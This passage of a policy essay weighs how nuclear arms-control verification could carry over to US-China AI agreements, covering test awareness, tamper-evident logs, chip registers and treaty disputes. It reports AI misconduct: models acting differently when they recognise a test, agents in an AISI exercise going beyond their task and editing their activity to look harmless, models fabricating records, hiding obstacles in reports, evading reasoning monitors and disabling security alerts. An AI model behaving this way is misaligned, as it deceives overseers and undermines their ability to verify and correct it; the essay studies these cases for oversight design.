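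In their written reasoning, the models recognized the test as such in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of cases, depending on the model. They also mistook real work for a test in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases. Their success depended most on what they thought was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took a genuine warning for a trick.

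Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the model. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong one substantially lowered it. The study covered only six models and matched tests to real cases approximately. Still, Gravity7 reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar with Gemini, which took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game.

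Measurements from the newest models mostly show evaluation awareness rising. Anthropic examined transcripts of its behavioral audits together with readings of the model's internal activity, and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to correct a test result for awareness.

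In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), put two Anthropic models in a test environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

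Other companies' models show the same trend. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reviewed Google's safety report on its newest model and found awareness "much higher" but its effect unclear, with evidence in both directions. Testers cannot solve this by discarding the cases in which a model mentions the test, because Anthropic found that awareness in Mythos 5 was "not always verbalized."

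Test recognition can greatly raise the upper bound that the 3/n rule gives. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests, near the top of the range that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and never commits a violation when it does. Of 10,000 tests without a violation, only 2,000 would then be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The bound would rise from 0.03 to 0.15 percent, or 1,500 violations a day if the model performs a million tasks a day. If the model recognized 99 percent of tests, only 100 would count as evidence, the testers would not know which ones, and the bound would rise to 3 percent, or 30,000 violations a day.

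Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a party's models could also fail an agreed test while behaving as promised in real use. Its rival would then accuse it of a violation that had not happened. Better results do not necessarily show that a party is keeping its promise, either. METR considered it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. If future models showed much less bad behavior, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

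Developers can make tests more realistic, and OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between how models behave in tests and in use. But according to Infobae, the company finds that each generation of models detects flaws in test environments that the previous one missed, so a model may detect that a test is artificial even if its predecessor did not. An AI treaty therefore could not keep the same test in its protocol for a decade, as New START did with its procedure for neutron detectors.

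Some companies now let outsiders examine how good their tests are. In November 2026, the AI research organization Transluce announced a six-week arrangement under which its staff would work at OpenAI's offices and review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Their role resembles that of the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, except that OpenAI is not Transluce's rival. American inspectors could also report to Washington without Moscow's approval, whereas OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

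### New conduct from the same inventory

Adding warheads to a missile took time, and inspectors could count them afterward. Changing an AI system's behavior can take a few seconds, and often doesn't change any of the items an inspector would count.

| Change | Chips | Hash of the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Same | Same | One sentence cut Fable 5.2's shortcuts from 34 to 7 percent |
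| New memory or tools | Same | Same | A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra from 54.8 to 99.9 percent |
| Safety filters switched off | Same | Same | AISI's agents could attempt attacks that the filters normally block |
| Retraining | Same | Different | GPT-6.2 Astra omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra |

A register of hashes would reveal only the retraining, and would not show whether the change was important. The parties could register the whole configuration, including the instructions, tools and filters. This might work for a few military systems that rarely change, but it would not work for a commercial model, because every business customer writes its own instructions and connects its own tools. If 1,000 customers each had their own configuration and the parties required 10,000 tests of each, a single version of the model would need 10 million tests.

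New versions also arrive quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The new version did about as well on most alignment tests but worse on some measures, so the parties could not assume that good conduct would carry over. After about two months, they would have had to start again on the 3 million clean tests needed for a bound of one violation a day.

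### Breaches that nobody ordered

If a country has 700 deployed missiles, its government decided to have them. A government or company decides which AI systems to run and what to tell them, but it cannot guarantee what they will do.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were trying to solve the exercise, and nobody at AISI had told them to deceive anyone. AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so in several runs the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The misconfiguration does not explain every case, because in other runs an agent acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

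These results are weak evidence of how often such behavior happens in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and not told the agents to stay away from real people. It cannot say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world. It found no evidence of resulting harm, and a human maintainer refused to approve the malicious code.

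The timing is more relevant to a treaty. The activity ran from July 25 to July 28, when a security alert about unusual data transfers led staff to look at what the agents were doing. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. If Britain had promised a rival that no AI system under its control would attack foreign computers, it would have been breaking that promise for up to three days without knowing it. It could have honestly declared compliance and been wrong, which is much less likely when a government declares how many missiles it has.

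Some breaches would come from misunderstood instructions. Infobae recounts a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. If a treaty had required that monitoring to stay on, this would have been a violation, although neither the user nor the company wanted one and the agent had arguably followed its orders.

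An owner does control how closely it monitors its AI systems and how quickly it responds to problems. After a series of incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use, which is some evidence that tests based on actual incidents can predict behavior. A party could more confidently promise to monitor its systems, stop them and report what happened than promise that nothing would ever go wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar allowance for error when they limited nuclear test yields but agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

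### Counting acts in a log

Help Net Security writes, "Software leaves nothing to weigh or count." This is true of a model stored on a disk, but an operator can record what the model does. AISI could list 19 actions because it had transcripts of all 122 runs, which its staff searched with software and then read. Hsu and Arnesen could study real conduct because OpenAI keeps records of how people use Codex. With good enough records, inspectors could check what happened instead of predicting it from tests.

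An AI agent affects the world mainly through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to send a message, run a program or transfer money. A tool call has a clear beginning and end, unlike a plan or a tendency. A log entry could hold the time, hashes of the running model and its instructions, the tool, the request and the result. The hardware attestation described earlier could help confirm that the model in the log was the one running.

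The other side would have to know that nobody had edited the log. To make edits detectable, the logging software can include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If the operator deletes or changes entry 500, every hash from that point on changes. Once an hour, the operator sends the latest hash to the other side. It is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the contents. The operator would have at most an hour to rewrite anything, because a log altered later would no longer match the hashes already sent. Inspectors could then pick hours at random and examine the entries, or have an agreed program examine them and return only the answer.

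Suppose two countries agreed that a human had to approve every order an AI system sent to a weapon. Each order in the log would need an officer's digital signature, and the limit on unsigned orders would be zero. A program could count the unsigned orders without anyone interpreting the system's purpose. The count could not show whether the officer had thought about an order before signing it, so it would verify only part of a promise of human control, but that part would still be useful.

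A hash chain protects the entries in a log, but its main weakness is that it cannot show that the operator logged everything. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ weights needs about 10¹⁵ operations to write a thousand-word answer, which takes one chip about 2.6 seconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is roughly one billionth of a day's computation in a cluster of 30,000 chips, so a power meter that could expose a hidden training run could not detect one unlogged answer. A device that recorded everything entering and leaving the cluster might catch the answer, but someone could also run a copy of the model on a few chips elsewhere.

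The models could also falsify the log. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists adversarial auditing among the company's methods, and Infobae reports that its audits found models fabricating records without telling the user. In the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. METR mentions incidents at OpenAI in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. The logging software would therefore have to run where the model could not alter it and record the tool calls themselves, not the model's account of them.

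Recording the model's written reasoning as well would help investigators, but a treaty should not depend on it. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read this reasoning.

Finally, someone has to separate the harmful log entries from the harmless ones. If a model carried out a million tasks a day with 50 tool calls each, its log would grow by 50 million entries a day. A program that wrongly flagged one harmless entry in a thousand would give reviewers about 50,000 false alarms a day. By comparison, AISI's staff had only 122 runs to review. Logs are therefore most promising for checking rules that a program can apply without judgment, on a small number of systems.

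### Is it a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg's objection holds up well against a broad promise about conduct, such as a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks. The brief, the phishing campaign and the protein design could come from the same chips and weights, and no inventory would tell them apart. A complete log might, though, because sending thousands of deceptive emails takes tool calls that writing a brief does not. Their example shows that inspectors cannot verify conduct from an inventory, which is a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude generated most of the text of the section that makes this argument, and that its ideas came out of a conversation with the model.)

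They also extend the objection to inputs, writing that computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity are the real units of competition and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." Yet they want strict export controls on chips, including "the chips already in the wild," and on access to chips through cloud services. A government could not enforce such controls without some idea of how many chips there are, where they are and who uses them, which is much of what a treaty's verifiers would need to know.

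Dodge and Hochberg can reasonably reply that export controls can do some good even if some chips get through, because every chip that does not reach China slows it down, whereas a treaty that one side evades could hurt the side that obeys it. They expect American companies to comply because courts enforce treaties in the United States, and they expect China to cheat. But this argument is about whether verification would be good enough against a determined cheater. The nuclear treaties had to meet the same test, so the argument does not depend on AI being different in kind from nuclear weapons.

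Cloud computing poses a practical problem for a chip register. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organizations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. Those chips could be in another country and belong to a foreign company. Even an accurate register of owners and locations would not show who was using the computing power, so the register would also have to cover large rentals.

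## Deciding whether a breach has happened and what follows

Monitors supply photographs, measurements and logs, and a government then decides whether they show a violation. None of the treaties discussed here required certainty. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could attain. The experts asked whether verification was adequate, and graded their confidence from high to very low.

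### How much doubt was acceptable

In *SALT II*, written for a mock Senate hearing organized by Ohio State University, Milburn and Watman (1979) defined verification as adequate if it made timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. In their view, the United States needed to catch a hidden force big enough to matter while there was still time to react. It did not need to catch every breach, since no court could compel either superpower to obey a verdict.

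They argued that SALT II passed this test. A major weapons program took at least ten years to go from research to deployment. After research, it had to go through development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors could observe all four stages. Even with only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the United States would miss all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). The calculation treats the stages as independent, which makes that figure too low, because a state that hides one stage well has probably prepared to hide the next.

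Weapons took a long time to develop, which also made gaps in monitoring tolerable. In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had followed Soviet missile tests. The New York Times reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify a new treaty adequately. But he also argued that the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete anything that might violate the treaty.

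The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective," the standard that Woolf describes. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes negotiator Paul Nitze's version from the INF hearings, in which a timely response would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation." Nitze's version is close to Milburn and Watman's definition but puts more weight on the response. William Colby, a former CIA director, thought the INF Treaty met the standard. He told senators that the Soviet Union could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons," but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times (1988)).

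A government that wants to keep a treaty can abuse this standard by calling every violation insignificant. Critics at the Heritage Foundation, in *The Verification Issue*, accused supporters of arms control of doing so in the 1980s. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a requirement that partly answers this criticism: verification of START I should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

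The IAEA had to express the same idea in numbers, because its inspectors need a schedule. Its safeguards glossary sets the significant quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time available for detection should roughly match this conversion time. Inspectors therefore check material more often if it could be turned into bomb components sooner.

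These conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even with this cautious assumption, the agency remains uncertain about many states. Mauricio Baker reports that for 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both standard safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

How much doubt to accept is a political choice, as the 1963 argument over three or seven test-ban inspections a year illustrates. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. Three randomly chosen visits would have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Seismologists could help estimate such odds, but their science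 could not determine whether 28 percent was enough to deter Moscow or whether 55 percent was worth the extra opportunities for espionage.

Arguments about verification are often really about whether people want arms control at all, according to the preface of Allan Krass's 1985 SIPRI book *Verification*. Washington's dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields may be an example. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, recalls that a committee of six agencies split evenly in 1987 on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office thought it had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreed. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation, and his successor withdrew the charge in 1990.

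### Settling questions in private

Most suspicions of a breach never became formal charges. From 1972, American and Soviet officials could raise them in the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. The INF Treaty and New START had similar bodies. Privacy let a government ask about something odd without publicly disclosing what its satellites had detected, and let the other side correct a mistake without embarrassment.

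Some suspicions of a breach were wrong. In 1975 American officials suspected the Soviet Union of trying to blind their satellites with lasers. They raised the matter with Moscow and later concluded that the satellites had picked up fires along natural gas pipelines. Other suspicions were right, but the problem was easy to resolve. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers in early 1976, the United States complained and the Soviet Union largely caught up.

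The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission dealt with several small violations. On nearly 200 occasions the Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers, which the treaty mostly forbade, and notified the United States each time. It changed the practice after discussions in the commission. Soviet crews also parked some SS-20s just outside the boundaries of two elimination sites, so the boundaries were moved. Hafemeister lists six violations of this sort, none of them militarily significant, and attributes them mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

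A commission can clear up misunderstandings but has no power to make a government admit a violation. Milburn and Watman suggested treating a government's reply to a complaint as further evidence, since a forthcoming answer should lower suspicion and an evasive one should raise it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could demand a correction, warn that it was watching, or threaten to stop observing the same restraint.

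Secrecy was also a political problem. In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a long list of alleged Soviet violations, and the public had little basis for judging it. In SIPRI's *Verification*, Krass complains that official secrecy had left people with "little more than leaks and guesswork." An AI commission would face the same problem, and companies that want their own secrets kept would make it worse.

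### The record of serious disputes

**The Krasnoyarsk radar.** The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. The restriction kept them from guiding a nationwide missile defense. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the coast it faced. Soviet officials said it would track spacecraft.

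The United States rejected this explanation and said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the problem was solved. In 1987 the Soviet Union let American members of Congress visit the unfinished building. Two years later its foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union took the radar down. Hafemeister calls the radar a clear violation but says it would not have helped much in shooting down American missiles, while the Heritage Foundation counted missile-tracking radar among the militarily significant violations. The radar took so long to build that it was still not operating after the two governments had argued about it for six years.

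**The SS-23s in Eastern Europe.** This case is less reassuring about detection. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, missiles that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. American officials had not known any were there. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have 72 between them. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, but the United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty.

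Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles they shared with West Germany. The 72 missiles equaled about 4 percent of the 1,846 the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. That share was tolerable by the standards of the time, but satellites and inspectors had missed the missiles.

**Russia's 9M729.** The INF Treaty also banned new missiles of the kinds it eliminated. American inspections under the treaty had ended in May 2001, ten years after both sides finished destroying their declared missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable. American officials later said that Russia tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, in two ways that each looked permitted. In one, it flew beyond 500 kilometers, where the banned range began, from a fixed test launcher,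 which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. In the other, it flew less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Analysts had to recognize that both were tests of the same missile.

The United States began raising its concerns with Russia in 2013, and Russia denied everything. In October 2016, the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, but the meeting did not resolve the dispute (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). Russia later deployed several battalions equipped with the missile. In December 2017, the Trump administration announced diplomatic, military and economic measures in response (Congressional Research Service). The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

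After withdrawal, the United States could build similar missiles, but Russia could also deploy as many as it liked. A witness at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2019 had argued that violations were easier to expose and reverse inside the treaty than outside it, but six years of dispute before withdrawal had not reversed this one.

Russia announced the breach that broke New START's verification system, so nobody had to detect it. Inspections had paused during the pandemic, and in November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that was to discuss restarting them. On February 21, 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation and said he would not let the United States and NATO inspect Russian nuclear sites. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits. Its last published total, from September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling.

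The United States responded by withholding its own data and, in June 2023, revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, which it called a lawful countermeasure. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty lapsed on February 5, 2026. The Trump administration wants any successor to include China, while Russia wants it to include Britain and France.

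Strong verification did not preserve either treaty. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The paper attributes these high scores largely to political symmetry between the parties. The scores measure a treaty's provisions, so they give little indication of whether governments will keep applying the treaty when relations deteriorate.

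### Two meanings of failure

Mauricio Baker's finding that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failure depends on his definition of failure, which is that a serious violation goes undetected. By that definition, the 9M729 missile case is a success, or at least not a failure. The United States accused Russia of a violation about five years after development of the missile began and about two years before testing was complete. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty.

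Baker is careful about how much this proves. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the worst possible violation, keeping far more strategic weapons than a treaty allowed, so nobody knows whether the system would have caught it. The SS-23s also complicate his conclusion, because they probably violated a treaty with one of the verification systems he considers strongest, and Washington learned about them from an East German announcement. Seventy-two missiles may be too few to count as a *major* failure, but some commitments will need a stricter standard. Intelligence and flight-test monitoring exposed the 9M729 after inspections had ended.

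Dodge and Hochberg judge the same history by whether states obeyed and whether anyone punished them when they didn't. They describe the Soviet and Russian record as "extremely poor" and compare it with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to stop. By this measure, the 9M729 case was a failure no matter how early the United States detected the missile, because Russia kept it.

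Their description of the Soviet record is too sweeping. General John Chain, who was no dove, told senators in the 1980s that the Soviets had "complied with the large majority of the treaties," according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. Under the INF Treaty alone, the Soviets destroyed missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads. Hafemeister criticizes a 1993 government report to Congress for devoting twenty times as much space to Soviet violations of that treaty as to compliance with it.

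Dodge and Hochberg are right that a breach can be detected without the agreement being enforced. North Korea is a stronger example of this than Versailles. Soon after it accepted safeguards, IAEA inspectors discovered that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Despite years of diplomacy, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Baker's evidence suggests that rivals can build a system that detects large violations of slow-moving limits, but it does not show that they will agree on how to respond. An AI agreement would also leave them much less time to decide.

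### When a violation takes a month

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a party has a lawful data center with 100,000 chips. If each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If inspectors come on a known date every three months, the party can start a prohibited month-long training run the day after they leave and finish it about two months before they return. Surprise visits help only a little. Four visits a year at random times would have about a 27 percent chance of catching the run in progress, and raising that to 90 percent would take about 29 visits a year. With tamper-proof records, inspectors on a quarterly visit could discover the run afterward, but by then the model could be two months old. A cap on training therefore needs continuous monitoring,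 with inspections only as a backup.

The table compares this timetable with the older ones. The copying times are for the 800-gigabyte model used in earlier examples. The shorter time assumes a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and the longer one assumes 100 megabits per second.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A major new weapon, from research to deployment (Milburn and Watman) | At least 10 years |
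| The 9M729, from the start of development to the end of testing (Baker) | 7 years |
| Low-enriched uranium to bomb components (IAEA) | 3 to 12 months |
| A 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips | 29 days |
| Plutonium metal to bomb components (IAEA) | 7 to 10 days |
| Copying a finished model | 11 minutes to 18 hours |

A training run is thus much faster than a missile program but no faster than the last steps toward a bomb, which the IAEA has had to plan for. Its approach suggests setting the significant quantity of unmonitored chips at the number that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run during the longest gap in monitoring. Such a run takes about 2.9 million chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by the number of days), so the significant quantity would be about 32,000 chips for gaps of up to 90 days and about 96,000 for gaps of up to 30 days. A million chips that could work together efficiently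 would need only three days.

Unlike the 8 kilograms of plutonium, this quantity would shrink. If training efficiency tripled every year, after two years the same 100,000 chips could train an equally capable model in a little over three days.

These figures assume the chips are already installed and running. A party that had to build the data center first would need months more, and rivals could watch the construction. In Milburn and Watman's calculation, an observer with a 50 percent chance of noticing each of four stages has a 6 percent chance of missing them all. If the chips and buildings are already lawful, only training and deployment remain, and the chance of missing both is 25 percent.

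A finished training run gives a strategic advantage only after the developer has refined, tested and deployed the model and a military has worked out how to rely on it. Nobody knows how long that would take for a given model. It could take a year for a weapons system that needs new hardware, or days for a model that finds software vulnerabilities.

Monitors also need time to assess suspicious activity after they notice it. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique from the SALT II debate, notes that the Soviet SS-19 missile first flew in early 1973, but American intelligence took until early 1975 to estimate its size confidently enough to question Moscow. A two-year delay was tolerable because the missile would be in service for decades. If data center monitors took two years to settle whether a run had exceeded the cap, the disputed model would probably be obsolete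 by then.

Nitze's standard implies that the total time needed to detect a violation, agree on what it is, and respond must be shorter than the time the violator needs to gain a significant advantage. Technology can speed up detection, but only prior agreement can do much to shorten the dispute over what the violation is, which is why War on the Rocks recommends that the parties define a significant breach and its consequences in advance.

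How strict verification has to be depends on what one hidden run could achieve. If it would give a state lasting dominance, even a 5 percent chance of missing it might be too much, and perhaps no agreement would be worth signing. Panda and McKeon think uncertainty about a rival's capabilities encourages designing verification around worst cases like this one, and they advise against it. Their advice is sound when a violation gives a temporary lead, but it is harder to follow for governments that believe the worst case is likely. Such governments might do better to seek limits on the chips themselves, which take longer to evade.

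### What remains once the model exists

The best time to respond is before the run ends. Stopping it on day 15 would still leave the developer with a file containing the results of about half the planned computation, which it could use to resume the run elsewhere. But the developer would have to find another 100,000 chips or wait longer.

Once the training run ends, destroying the forbidden item, as was done at Krasnoyarsk, no longer works as a remedy. The violator cannot prove that it deleted the model, so the other side would have to assume that the model survived.

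Restricting the violator's hardware would still limit how it could use the model. If each copy needs ten chips, cutting 100,000 chips to 1,000 would reduce the number of copies running at once from 10,000 to 100. An agreement could require a violator to shut down and seal most of its chips. That would hurt a country that wanted to run many AI workers or hackers, but it depends on cooperation from a government that has just cheated. Other countries could stop supplying new chips without the violator's consent, though the chips it already has would keep working for years.

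The injured party could also train a forbidden model of its own. This is Milburn and Watman's reciprocal violation, and it would be much faster than with missiles. If both sides have the same chips and methods, the violator's lead equals the time the injured party takes to detect the run and decide to respond. If it detects the run after 90 days and decides immediately, the lead would be 90 days. If it first spends six more months in a consultative commission, the lead would be about nine months.

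The prospect of such a quick reply might deter a government that wants an advantage over its rival, because the advantage would be brief. A quick reply would not help if the cap was meant to prevent dangerous models from existing at all, because it would produce a second one. A treaty with that purpose would have to rely on penalties outside AI, such as trade sanctions, and the 9M729 dispute suggests that a determined government may accept the penalties rather than comply.

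A state that learned of a forbidden hacking model could sometimes defend itself without waiting for anyone to agree that a breach had occurred. It could start finding and repairing flaws in its own networks the same day. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it had not yet released, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including one that had been in an operating system for 27 years. The company gave selected defenders access to the model first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the danger, but a delay helps if defenders use it to repair flaws that a rival's later model could otherwise exploit.

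## Possible AI commitments tested against the treaty features

In September 2026 David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, said it would be impossible to verify whether China honored any commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His claim is too broad, because inspectors could count the objects of some AI commitments but not of others. Here are five commitments that the United States and China might make, from the most countable to the least:

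1. Cluster cap: neither side connects more than 100,000 advanced chips into one cluster.
2. Training notice: each side tells the other before it starts a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.
3. Pre-release tests: each side runs an agreed set of tests on every large model before releasing it.
4. Intrusion ban: neither side uses AI to break into the other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.
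5. Honesty promise: neither side deploys AI systems that tend to deceive the people overseeing them.

The table scores each commitment on six treaty features. "Strong" means a treaty method carries over with tools that mostly exist, "partial" means it carries over with a serious gap, and "weak" means it has no usable counterpart. The scores are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

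| Feature | Cluster cap | Training notice | Pre-release tests | Intrusion ban | Honesty promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted item | Strong: a chip is a discrete object | Partial: monitors have to estimate FLOP | Partial: completed tests are countable, but new instructions can change the results | Weak: one campaign may contain many acts | Weak: a tendency has no unit |
| Declaration | Strong: a register can list chips and sites | Strong: developers plan large runs in advance | Strong: a hash ties each result to one file | Weak: no state will declare its hacking operations | Weak: a party can be honestly wrong about its own systems |
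| Outside check | Strong: large sites need visible power and cooling | Partial: satellites can show a busy site but not its task | Partial: outsiders notice a public release but not internal use | Partial: victims can examine their own networks | Weak: successful deception goes unnoticed |
| Inspection | Strong: inspectors can count a random sample | Partial: repeating parts of a run still has unsolved problems | Partial: inspectors can repeat the tests, but models may recognize them | Weak: most of the evidence is inside intelligence agencies | Weak: nobody can read a tendency from the weights |
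| Protection of secrets | Strong: a count reveals little beyond size and location | Partial: code, data and timing are valuable | Partial: a demonstration kept both sides' data private | Weak: an accuser may reveal how it caught the attacker | Partial: tests can run in a guarded building, but logs of real use are private |
| Time to respond | Partial: building takes months, but linking existing sites is quicker | Partial: a notice gives warning, but a secret run could finish in a month | Partial: tests come before release, but the developer may already be using the model | Weak: damage may come before detection | Weak: one update can change the tendency |

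Research on verification has concentrated on the countable end of this range. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorized training or data centers.

A treaty that required tests before release would not cover a model that a company or an army uses only internally. China already requires some security assessments before launch, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that these rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access while a model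 is in training. That would close the gap, but rivals would find each other's evaluators much harder to accept than domestic ones.

The intrusion ban scores slightly better than the honesty promise on outside checks because a break-in has a victim, who can look for traces. If an AI system successfully deceives its overseers, nobody knows to look for traces.

The order reflects how easily each commitment can be checked, not how valuable it would be. A cluster cap is the easiest to check, but it would help a government worried about deceptive AI only indirectly, because developers can also train a deceptive model on a smaller cluster.

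### A draft agreement built on chips

The most detailed proposal so far relies on countable inputs to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI. Scher and colleagues think such AI could cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition to stop its development.

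The draft has three thresholds for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Government reports it in advance, even if a company is doing the training; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

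These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. Test results are secondary in their draft and help officials decide when to change the thresholds.

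The draft also requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

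The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. Under favorable assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a little unmonitored training, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

The main difficulty is finding clusters this small. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their treaty therefore restricts clusters that agencies could miss, and it would depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to help find them.

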